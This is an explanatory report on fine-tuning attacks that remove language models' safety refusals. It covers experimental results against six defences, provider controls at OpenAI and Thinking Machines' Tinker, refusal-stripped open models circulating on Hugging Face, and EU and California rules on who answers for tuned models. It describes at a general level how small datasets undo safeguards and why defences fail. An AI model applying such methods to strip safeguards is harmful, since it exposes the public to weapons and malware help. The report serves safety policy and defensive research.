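In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. That count includes rises as small as 0.022, so the average rise of 0.372 is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences had made practically no difference by the end. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

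A defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the Zephyr model. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr answered only 42.5% of general-knowledge and reasoning questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. On another model, harmfulness with VAA peaked at 0.363 and then fell, but general ability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker would have little use for a model like that, so a rise in harmfulness doesn't always mean the attack succeeded.

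The study is limited because the team ran each combination once, used one source of harmful data, and adapted one of the six defences from a different purpose. They also can't tell whether VAA would have kept protecting Zephyr under a longer attack.

### Why a hosted provider is better placed

Zloczower and colleagues assume an attacker who has downloaded the weights and controls everything done to them afterwards, including how long they are trained. The developer can protect the model only before release and cannot enforce that protection later.

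A hosted provider still runs the training, so it can limit the number of steps and the learning rate, keep a safety term in the loss at every step, test the resulting model and refuse to serve it. The study left out the part of Antibody that runs during the customer's job because that part needs a provider in control. The 72 runs are therefore strong evidence against relying on these defences in a released model, but much weaker evidence against using them in a fine-tuning service.

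A cap on training isn't enough by itself, though. In most of the runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, at about the same point as in the undefended models. The 2023 tests also removed refusals with far less training than any reasonable cap would allow. If customers can start a new job from an already tuned model, they can get around a per-job limit, so the provider would have to count all the training a model has had.

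A safety term that stays in place throughout training is more promising but has not had a comparable independent test. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Antibody kept harmful answers below 10% in jobs of up to 100 epochs. The longest jobs ran for about 6,250 steps (1,000 examples at a batch size of 16), compared with 3,375 in each of the 72 runs. However, only some of the data was harmful, and harmful answers rose considerably when the learning rate was increased to 0.0001, the highest rate in the 72 runs.

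It isn't publicly clear whether any provider uses these methods. OpenAI and Microsoft describe screens and safety tests, but a provider could also run an auditor or add a safety term without customers noticing, like the extra safeguards that Fraser and colleagues suspected at OpenAI. Egler and colleagues include researchers at Anthropic and at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, and planned to publish the auditor's code. That makes the auditor easy for a provider to try, but it doesn't show that either company uses it.

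## Who may fine-tune: OpenAI's closure, Tinker and open weights

Besides checking fine-tuning jobs, a provider can decide who may submit them. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages between May 2026 and January 2027. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, has instead widened access. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, started with a waiting list in October 2025 and opened to everyone that December. But people can also download an open-weight model and remove its refusals without permission from either company. The amount of harm an access rule prevents therefore depends on what excluded users can get elsewhere.

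### OpenAI stops taking jobs

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027.

Customers can keep using their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. It will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, so a company that tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the tuned model for about a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, as the replacement for all four. Customers won't be able to tune it on the self-serve platform, because OpenAI is adding no new models there during the wind-down, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026).

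OpenAI dates its notice of these four retirements to 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. Its minimum notice for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI doesn't explain why it gave less notice here.

Sawers, who writes for the software company Tessl, also quotes OpenAI's email explaining the closure to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. In an earlier email, which a customer posted under the title *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons for retiring a batch of models. OpenAI doesn't mention misuse in its public timeline or in the passages Sawers quotes, though the closure may still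 reduce it.

Some people in the industry agree with OpenAI's account. Rinat Abdullin, the founder of an AI consultancy, wrote that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and time-consuming compared with the alternatives. As recently as 2025, though, OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to companies as the "tailored option".

Customers complained on OpenAI's developer forum. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one guessed that the company wanted to save money and said the change hurt the main appeal of its services. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another asked whether the money and computing power that went into a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted when OpenAI retired the base model. The tuned model will stop working with the January shutdown. The same thread includes complaints about steep price rises in 2026 and about products that leave no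 room for machine-learning experiments, as well as a guess that OpenAI was short of computing power. These few posts don't show how many customers object.

OpenAI's claim about cost is probably true for many customers but not all. A company that replaces its tuned model with 2,000 tokens of instructions has to send those instructions with every request, which adds two billion tokens over a million requests.

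The closure applies to "self-serve" jobs, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it will still tune models for large customers under negotiated contracts. It does say that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team. The offer doesn't mention tuned models. It might keep an existing one running, but it wouldn't let the customer train a new one.

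Switching to another provider is easier. Sawers reports that Google still offers managed fine-tuning for Gemini, as Amazon does for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft's documentation has also listed three versions of GPT-4.1 for fine-tuning, so customers who lose access at OpenAI may still be able to tune an OpenAI model.

### How Tinker let people in

Tinker began as a private beta, and developers and research groups had to request access, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*. Early users came from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* describes a waiting list from which the company would approve people over time. BGR itself suggests that this vetting could help prevent abuse, but neither outlet reports what the company asked applicants or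 how many it rejected, so the list may have been mainly a way to manage demand.

Tinker's waiting list lasted a little over two months. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) dates the general launch to 12 December. Thinking Machines wrote that day in its announcement, *Tinker*, that "Everybody can use Tinker now".

Most of the remaining controls are contractual. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers must give accurate account details and confirm that they aren't on a sanctions list. They also agree not to hide their identity, commit fraud, or promote violence or hatred. The company doesn't describe any document check to verify customers' identities.

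Thinking Machines reserves the right to review customers' data and use of the service, automatically or manually, but doesn't commit to doing so. It can suspend an account immediately for breaking the rules or posing a security risk. It doesn't describe a routine data screen in its main terms, or a safety test like the one OpenAI runs in 13 categories, though it may have undocumented checks. It makes customers responsible for their training data, regardless of its own legal duties as host.

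Tinker also gives customers more control over training than OpenAI's service does. They write their own training loop and choose their own loss function, while Tinker supplies the machines. This is useful to researchers, but it rules out some of the more promising protections, because a provider can't easily keep a safety term in the loss or cap the learning rate when the customer's code determines both.

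Customers can then save the weights for use outside Tinker, according to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*. The company's *Downloading Weights* explains that the download contains the LoRA weights. Anyone who adds them to the public base model has the complete tuned model, and that copy will keep working if Thinking Machines later suspends the account.

Customers may download open-weight models, such as those from the Qwen and Kimi families, and their modifications of those models. They may download Thinking Machines' own models only if the company agrees.

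### Hosted fine-tuning as a stage

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access to a model in steps, each taken only when the evidence supports it, because nobody can take back published weights. A developer might first let a small group query the model, then open monitored API access to the public, then offer hosted fine-tuning, and publish the weights last, if at all.

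The company accepts that a customer who can fine-tune a model can do more harm with it than one who can only prompt it. But it argues that hosting a model is still less risky than publishing its weights, because the host can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access.

The steps are meant to give defenders time. With early access, software companies can find and patch weaknesses before attackers get the same model. Fine-tuning access lets defenders build their own tools. For example, the team that won a cybersecurity contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities. But each step also gives access to more people who might misuse the model. Thinking Machines acknowledges this tension and says it still has to work out what evidence should move a model to the next step and what evidence should stop it.

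The argument is convincing for a host that keeps the weights. When Tinker customers download theirs, however, the company can see the training but not what happens afterwards. This may not add much risk, since the base models are already public and a customer with enough hardware could have trained them without Tinker. But the power to revoke access, which is central to the argument, is weak in the company's own service.

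Thinking Machines hasn't visibly used the intermediate stage for its own models either. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights and the fine-tuning service were both available when the company released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines' *tml free research api tier terms of service* forbids customers to fine-tune the proprietary models it hosts or to obtain their weights.

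### Inkling with its refusals removed

Before publishing Inkling and a lighter version called Inkling-Small, the company had to assume that someone would train the refusals out. It therefore fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Unlike the harmfulness rates of 2023, this tests whether the refusals had been hiding a dangerous ability beyond that of models anyone could already download. Thinking Machines reports that the compliant versions performed comparably with existing open-weight models on these tasks and provided no new "uplift", meaning extra help towards a dangerous goal.

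Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR AI, which had found weaknesses in GPT-4's fine-tuning in 2023, looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines says the testers found nothing that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open models. The company doesn't say whether they tested the versions without refusals.

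The fine-tuning result is useful but hard to check. In its account of the tests, the company gives its conclusion without scores and doesn't say how much data or computing it used. It describes training the models to comply, which mostly uncovers what they already know. A well-funded attacker might also teach a model new skills, which could make it more capable than the tested versions. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists the general problem as unsolved, namely how far safeguards degrade as an attacker spends more time, data and effort.

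The decision to publish rested on marginal risk, the harm that a new release makes possible beyond what was possible already:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{existing models} + \text{new model}) - R(\text{existing models})$$

Here $R$ is the total risk from whatever people can get. For illustration, suppose the best downloadable model can complete 40 of the 100 steps in some dangerous task. A new model that completes 38 adds almost nothing for an attacker who picks the best one, while a model that completes 45 adds five steps. A weaker model could still add risk if it were much easier to use. Thinking Machines says it considered this possibility too, including whether Inkling's handling of images and audio made harmful abilities more accessible.

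The reasoning works well for a single release but less well for a series. If five companies each publish a model that completes two more steps than the last, each can fairly call its own contribution small, yet the best downloadable model has gone from 40 steps to 50. To catch this cumulative increase, developers would have to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with their latest competitors.

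The decision to publish Inkling was also fairly easy. Programmer Simon Willison points out that Thinking Machines itself says Inkling isn't a frontier model. The company writes that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier, so the decision is weak support for publishing a much stronger model later.

### Altered models already in circulation

Versions of the existing models in that comparison are easy to find with their refusals removed. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested several of them, and The Irish Times republished the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. Altered models answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The newspaper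 doesn't mention having experts check whether the technical answers were correct, so its test has the same gap as the 2023 studies.

The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from the US broadcaster NPR, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face, has over 6,000 models altered by the same general method, up from about 600 in 2024.

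These counts show rapid growth, but they don't measure harm. The two totals probably overlap, and many entries may be versions of the same few base models. Thirteen million downloads across 3,500 models is an average of about 3,700 each, and one person or program can download a model many times. The original developers can't see what people do with the copies, which run on users' own computers. NPR found only anecdotes, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. It also reported legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulations of attacks for the police.

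The developers' replies emphasized testing before release. Google called the removal of safeguards a known challenge for all open models and said it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its models before release and withholds any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce that risk enough. Once the weights are public, developers have little besides contracts to control how they are used. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), for example, forbids users to remove Inkling's safeguards to do anything else the policy bans, but the company cannot monitor downloaded copies.

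None of this required access to a company's fine-tuning service. Even perfect checks at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wouldn't have stopped it.

### What a host can still withhold

A closed provider can reply that its best models outperform any that people can download. The Financial Times reports that open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones within six to 12 months, and NPR, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, puts the lag at less than a year. A lead this short matters most in areas such as cybersecurity, where companies can use the strongest closed models to find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally good open model.

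But this defence applies to the newest models, which OpenAI's self-serve customers weren't tuning. The version of GPT-4.1 they could tune dates from 14 April 2025, so it was nearly 13 months old when the closure began. If the estimates of the lag are roughly right, open models had caught up with it by then. Ending fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 therefore probably does little to hinder a determined attacker, although opening a frontier model to unrestricted fine-tuning could help one a lot.

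The effect of closure depends on what malicious customers do after losing access. If it turns away 100 of them and 90 get equally good help from an altered open model, it has stopped only ten. The real share who could switch this way is unknown and must vary with the purpose. Someone who wants fluent scam messages can probably switch easily, but someone who needs the best available help with a difficult cyberattack may not be able to.

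Hardware also limits switching. Inkling needs 600 GB of graphics memory in compressed form and 2 TB in full form, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Few people own machines with that much memory, so many users of the largest open-weight models will depend on a host that could refuse them. They can try several hosts, though, and smaller models run on ordinary computers.

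A provider that keeps the tuned weights, as OpenAI does, can monitor what customers do with them, which is an advantage against sustained misuse. If a customer runs a fraud operation on a tuned model, the provider may notice the pattern and switch the model off. Monitoring helps less against someone who needs only one answer, and Thinking Machines' terms don't oblige the company to monitor at all.

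The existence of altered open models is a weaker objection when the harm is accidental. A company whose support chatbot loses its refusals through careless training isn't trying to obtain dangerous answers, so their availability elsewhere doesn't matter to it. The chatbot's users still need someone to test it. Closure could help these customers if they follow OpenAI's advice and use prompts, which will keep the standard model's refusals intact. It could hurt them if they take the same bad data to a service without a documented safety test, or to their own machines, where they may have less protection than before.

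### Who is stopped and who is shut out

Access rules differ in which attackers they deter and in which honest customers they exclude.

| Rule | Hostile customers it stops | Honest customers it shuts out | Who can still do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | Those the host catches and suspends | Very few | Attackers the host doesn't notice; careless companies |
| Identity checks | Those who fear that someone will trace them | People without the right documents or with good reasons for anonymity | Attackers using another person's identity; careless companies |
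| Vetted access | Those who can't show a credible purpose | Small firms and researchers without a known institution | Approved organisations with bad data or a dishonest employee |
| Closure | All new ones | All new ones | Existing customers until the cut-off; anyone who goes elsewhere |

Sign-up for Tinker is now nearly open. Customers make a few promises about their identity, which the company doesn't say it verifies. Identity checks would make it harder for a suspended customer to return under another name.

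Vetting makes more work for everyone, and seems most worthwhile for models much more capable than any that people can download. For older models, it would keep out many small firms, while most attackers could download a substitute. Vetting also requires providers to judge whom to trust. Tinker's first users came from famous universities and an established research group, and a capable programmer without such connections might have waited longer.

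OpenAI's July rule let organisations continue fine-tuning if they had recently used a tuned model and excluded those that hadn't. This makes sense for winding down a product, but it doesn't sort customers by risk. The rule would exclude a hospital that had paused its project for three months while allowing a hostile customer with an active model to continue.

The closure also shuts out researchers who look for weaknesses. Qi and colleagues ran their 2023 tests as ordinary customers, without special permission from OpenAI. Outsiders won't be able to do that on its self-serve platform after 6 January 2027, and OpenAI hasn't announced a replacement for them. Thinking Machines offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits to study the safety of open-weight models, including whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning. However, its service terms forbid using Tinker for "benchmarking or competitive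 analysis" of the service, so a researcher who wants to test Tinker's own controls would be wise to get written permission first.

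## Legal responsibility for a fine-tuned model

Most of the checks and access limits described so far are voluntary, and the law matters most when they fail. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that tunes a model for a school app without realising that the training has also weakened the model's safeguards. The app then harms someone.

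When a fine-tuned model causes harm, up to three companies could have prevented it. The developer made the model, the host ran the training and serves the result, and the customer supplied the data and built the app. OpenAI is both developer and host when a customer fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's own service. When a customer fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through Microsoft, OpenAI is the developer and Microsoft is the host.

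The EU and California place most of their legal duties on developers of the most powerful models. Neither expressly requires a host to test each fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act assigns its duties to a model's "provider", defined as the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the market.

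The basic duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, though there are exceptions. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. A warning that fine-tuning can weaken refusals would fit well in that explanation, but the Commission's *General FAQ* doesn't include one in its list of what the explanation should contain.

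Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations qualifies. Providers must test these models, including adversarially, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

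Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also request information, demand access to models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025. OpenAI plans to retire one of these, GPT-4.1, before that deadline, though Microsoft may serve it for longer.

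### When a customer becomes a provider

The Commission calls someone who modifies another company's model a downstream modifier. The AI Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes a provider. The Commission says in its guidelines that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the modifier is then the provider of the modified model.

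To make this easier to apply, the Commission adds an indicative criterion, which is met when the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. Customers of closed models usually can't find out or estimate that figure, so the Commission also gives fallback values. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$.

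A standard approximation puts the computing for training at six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and the smallest job from the 2023 tests, ten examples repeated five times, at about 25,000 tokens in all. The job needs $6 \times 10^{11} \times 25{,}000$, or $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ operations. The table compares it with larger jobs on the same model.

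| Job | Tokens | Operations | Threshold for a systemic-risk model, as a multiple of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples, five epochs | 25,000 | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 220 million |
| The 340 examples from the GPT-4 test, three epochs | 263,000 | $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ | 21 million |
| A 1 GB file, three epochs | 750 million | $4.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 7,400 |
| A job that just reaches the threshold | 5.6 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 1 |

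Google Cloud accepts files of up to 1 GB for tuning Gemini 2.5, which is roughly 250 million tokens at four bytes per token. Even a job with a file that size would fall far short of 5.6 trillion tokens. Training on that many would cost about $44 million at OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas the job that removed most of that model's refusals cost less than 20 cents.

### Why a compute threshold misses the risk

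When the customer knows how much computing the original training took, the model's size drops out of the comparison:

$$\frac{6ND_{\text{tuning}}}{6ND_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3} \quad \text{means} \quad D_{\text{tuning}} > \frac{D_{\text{original}}}{3}$$

If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would have to train it on another five trillion to become a provider. The criterion in effect measures how much data the customer used, but whether the model stops refusing harmful requests depends much more on what the data trains it to do.

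Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't separate harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. A threshold low enough to cover training on ten harmful examples would also cover training on a thousand polite answers about deliveries, because the harmless job takes more compute.

The Commission had sensible reasons for basing its threshold on computing. Computing is fairly easy to estimate, and a company that has added ten lines of data has little to document. The Commission also says that few modifications may reach the threshold today and that the criterion is mainly meant for the future. Making every small customer a provider would be a poor remedy. If the original model has systemic risk, the customer would take on the same kinds of duties as the developer, including notifying the Commission, and a firm with a homework app doesn't have the staff or tests to meet them.

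It is unclear whether the threshold is a firm rule. The guidelines' broader standard is a significant change in systemic risk, which a short job could arguably meet by removing the refusals of a highly capable model. They also call for case-by-case assessment. But the European Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The guidelines also spell out exceptions above and below the separate threshold for whether a model is general-purpose, but none for the modifier threshold. A customer below the modifier threshold therefore probably won't face these duties in practice, although the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

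### Who modifies a hosted model

If the customer isn't the provider of the tuned model, the duties may stay with the original developer. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout that lifecycle.

Whether this covers a customer's fine-tuning job depends on who counts as having modified the model. The Commission says in a footnote that an important factor may be "who has the control over the model's weights", and gives fine-tuning through an API as its example.

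OpenAI runs the training, keeps the tuned weights and can withdraw the model. It would therefore be modifying its own model under the footnote's logic, and would remain responsible for the new version. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the customer chose the data and the purpose, and that OpenAI trained the model on the customer's behalf. Both arguments are open because control only "may be" important under the footnote.

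A Tinker customer can download the added weights and combine them with a public model. That customer controls the modified model and looks much more like a downstream modifier, but is almost certainly below the threshold.

It is less clear who is responsible for a model tuned through Microsoft's service. Microsoft controls the weights of a tuned GPT-4.1 but didn't develop the original, and it says it doesn't share customers' content with the companies that make the models. If the duties stay with OpenAI, the responsible company can't see what the customer trained the model to do. If Microsoft counts as the modifier, a single fine-tuning job falls below the threshold, so Microsoft gains no new duties as a provider. The guidelines don't discuss this kind of arrangement.

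The AI Act also has rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as the school app. A company that builds a model into its own system and sells it in the EU may be the provider of that system and must meet the requirements that apply to it. These rules could cover some accidental harm that the model rules miss, depending on what the product does. Compensation for an injured user is a separate question, and the Commission says its guidelines don't apply to liability law.

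### Safeguards that must withstand fine-tuning

The most direct EU text on fine-tuning attacks is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and providers who don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about five to 15 providers.

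Companies that sign the chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. They must also consider how easily people could remove a model's guardrails. If the remaining systemic risk is unacceptable, they must strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market.

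These promises would make it hard to justify unrestricted fine-tuning of a model that could seriously help with a biological attack. Researchers haven't yet shown that any defence holds against a determined attacker, so a signatory would need to rely on other barriers, such as filters outside the model or limits on who may fine-tune it. The Code lists data filtering, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and access for vetted users as examples of safeguards, but doesn't require any specific one.

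The Code is less clear about individual fine-tuning jobs. A signatory must update its safety report when further training materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies, and must finish a full risk assessment before it offers the changed model. The Code's glossary counts versions "fine-tuned for different purposes" as versions of the same model. A strict reading could require a full assessment for every customer job that weakens refusals, which would be impossible for a host with 100,000 jobs. It would be more workable for the developer to assess the fine-tuning service once, on the assumption that some customers will remove refusals, and again whenever the service changes.

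Signatories must also report serious incidents in which their model was directly or indirectly involved. The deadline runs from the day they learn of the model's involvement:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

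A developer may never learn that a fine-tuned version of its model played a part in an incident, especially if another company hosts it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to tell downstream modifiers and users how to report incidents. It also calls for an analysis of the cause, including any safeguards that failed. Microsoft's policy of keeping only the verdict of a safety test would make that analysis harder.

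The chapter would be of little help with the school app. It deals with systemic risks and always requires signatories to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A single chatbot giving a pupil bad advice probably isn't a systemic risk, though it is a serious problem for that pupil.

Taken together, the EU texts divide responsibility roughly as follows:

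| Company | Duties | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a systemic-risk model | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from removed refusals if it follows the Code | Whether each customer's tuned model counts as a version of its own |
| Host of another company's model | None specific to fine-tuning in the guidelines | Whether control of the weights makes it the modifier |
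| Customer | Provider duties for the model only after a very large modification; possible duties for its finished product | Who pays if the tuned model hurts someone |

### California and other US rules

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, also uses a computing-power threshold, covering models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

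A developer therefore can't stay below the compute threshold by leaving its own later training out of the count. If it uses $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations on initial training and $0.2 \times 10^{26}$ on reinforcement learning, the model is covered. The ten-example fine-tuning job makes no practical difference to such a total. The fine-tuning customer also doesn't appear to be a "frontier developer", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* defines as an entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a covered model.

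California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a covered model and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. The transparency report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and violations can lead to civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

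SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they do, and leaves the choice of safeguards to them. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes this as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. For example, developers would have to state whether they used third parties in their risk assessments, according to an analysis written for the California Legislature before the bill became law. A developer that used none could meet this requirement by saying so.

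Disclosure has some value for fine-tuning. A company that publicly describes its safeguards can be held to that description, and a customer could learn whether the developer considered the loss of refusals. But SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, so, like the EU's Code, it offers little to users of a badly tuned support chatbot.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes mandatory risk assessments overseen by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The bill also defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model. That definition doesn't settle who must test a fine-tuned model, but lawmakers could use it to assign that duty. After the veto, a working group that Newsom convened published a report in June 2025, and SB 53, a much narrower law, adopts the report's recommendations.

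New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it currently places no duties on anyone who tunes a model. NIST, the federal standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance on managing misuse of powerful models.

### What became of Stanford's recommendations

Henderson and colleagues wrote their brief in January 2024, three months after the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They made four main recommendations. Governments and companies have since partly implemented most of them, though not necessarily because of the brief.

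| Recommendation | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning | Partial. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations, and the EU requires developers to explain a model's limitations, without naming this one |
| Encourage companies to share their safety tools, so that customers can restore lost safeguards | Little. OpenAI and Microsoft keep their test prompts private, and the EU's Code lists sharing tools only as an option |
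| Give researchers guidelines and a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for responsible testing | Partial. Signatories of the EU's Code promise not to retaliate against certain outside evaluators |
| Recognise that a closed model with a fine-tuning API carries risks similar to an open one's | Partial. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to both |

The first recommendation would be the easiest to carry out. Providers could add a sentence to the upload page warning customers, such as a company that makes a school app, that fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken a model's refusals. The warning would be for customers who don't know about this risk, and it wouldn't stop attackers.

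Henderson and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't withhold safety mechanisms to gain a competitive advantage. Companies have security reasons to keep test prompts private, but they could still share their refusal training data or a tool that adds safety examples to a customer's file.

The comparison with open models was fairer in early 2024 than it is now. In their brief, Henderson and colleagues based it on how easily they had removed the safeguards of both open and closed models. Since then, OpenAI and Microsoft have documented tests that can block a tuned model, and a host can still withdraw one that passes. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that closed models might become easier to protect, with some loss of customers' privacy. They also wrote that no existing defence is foolproof, and later research hasn't overturned that.

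### Should the law require more?

A duty to screen training files would stop the most obvious abuse. In 2023, a GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 harmful examples that OpenAI's service had accepted. OpenAI and Microsoft already screen files, so the duty would mainly affect hosts that don't and prevent those that do from quietly stopping.

But the Alpaca dataset would pass such a screen, and so might the insecure code that made GPT-4o give harmful answers. Honest customers would also lose some privacy and have some fine-tuning jobs wrongly blocked. A law could reasonably require a basic screen for openly harmful files. It shouldn't treat a file that passes as proof of a safe model, because a host could then use the clean file as a defence when the tuned model causes harm.

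Mandatory re-testing would catch some of the models that screening misses. It would also protect the school-app company, which has no refusal test of its own and may not know it needs one.

Cost is a weaker objection than it first seems. Suppose a host sends 1,300 test prompts and each prompt and answer together take 300 tokens. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so for a model with 100 billion parameters the test needs

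$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 390{,}000 \approx 7.8 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. That is about five times as many as the ten-example training job. But if the job cost 20 cents, the test would cost about a dollar at the same price per operation, plus the cost of judging the answers. A minimum fee per job could cover this.

Writing a good test into law is harder, because some tuned models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. If regulators fixed the questions, hosts would have a reason to make their models pass those and test nothing else. A better rule would require hosts to compare each tuned model with its original, use some prompts based on the customer's data, and keep enough of the results for a regulator to check. Keeping results conflicts with promises such as Microsoft's to keep only the verdict, so the rule might need a short time limit on storage.

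The host should carry this duty because only the host always has the training file, the original model and the tuned model. If a different company developed the original model, that company should supply tests for the dangers it knows about. The customer is less able to run those tests than the host or the developer, but it knows where its data came from and who will use the product. It makes sense for the customer to answer for its choice of data and users, and for the host to answer if it serves a model that has failed testing.

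Identity checks would hinder some deliberate attackers, but they would not prevent accidental damage, and many attackers could use an altered open-weight model instead. Requiring checks for all fine-tuning would therefore burden many honest customers for a modest gain. The case for checks is much stronger for the few models that could help with a large cyberattack or a biological weapon more than models people can already download. The EU's Code leans this way in suggesting vetted access.

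The evidence is strongest for a safe harbour for researchers. Outsiders found most of the weaknesses described here, often as paying customers whom the host could have suspended. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account partway through their study, and Tinker's terms forbid benchmarking the service. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't help a university team because they cover certain employees of frontier developers.

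The objection to protecting researchers is that attackers would call themselves researchers and real researchers can be careless. Henderson and colleagues found that some researchers had published detailed descriptions of cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites. Protection therefore needs conditions, and the European Commission's Code already has usable ones. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

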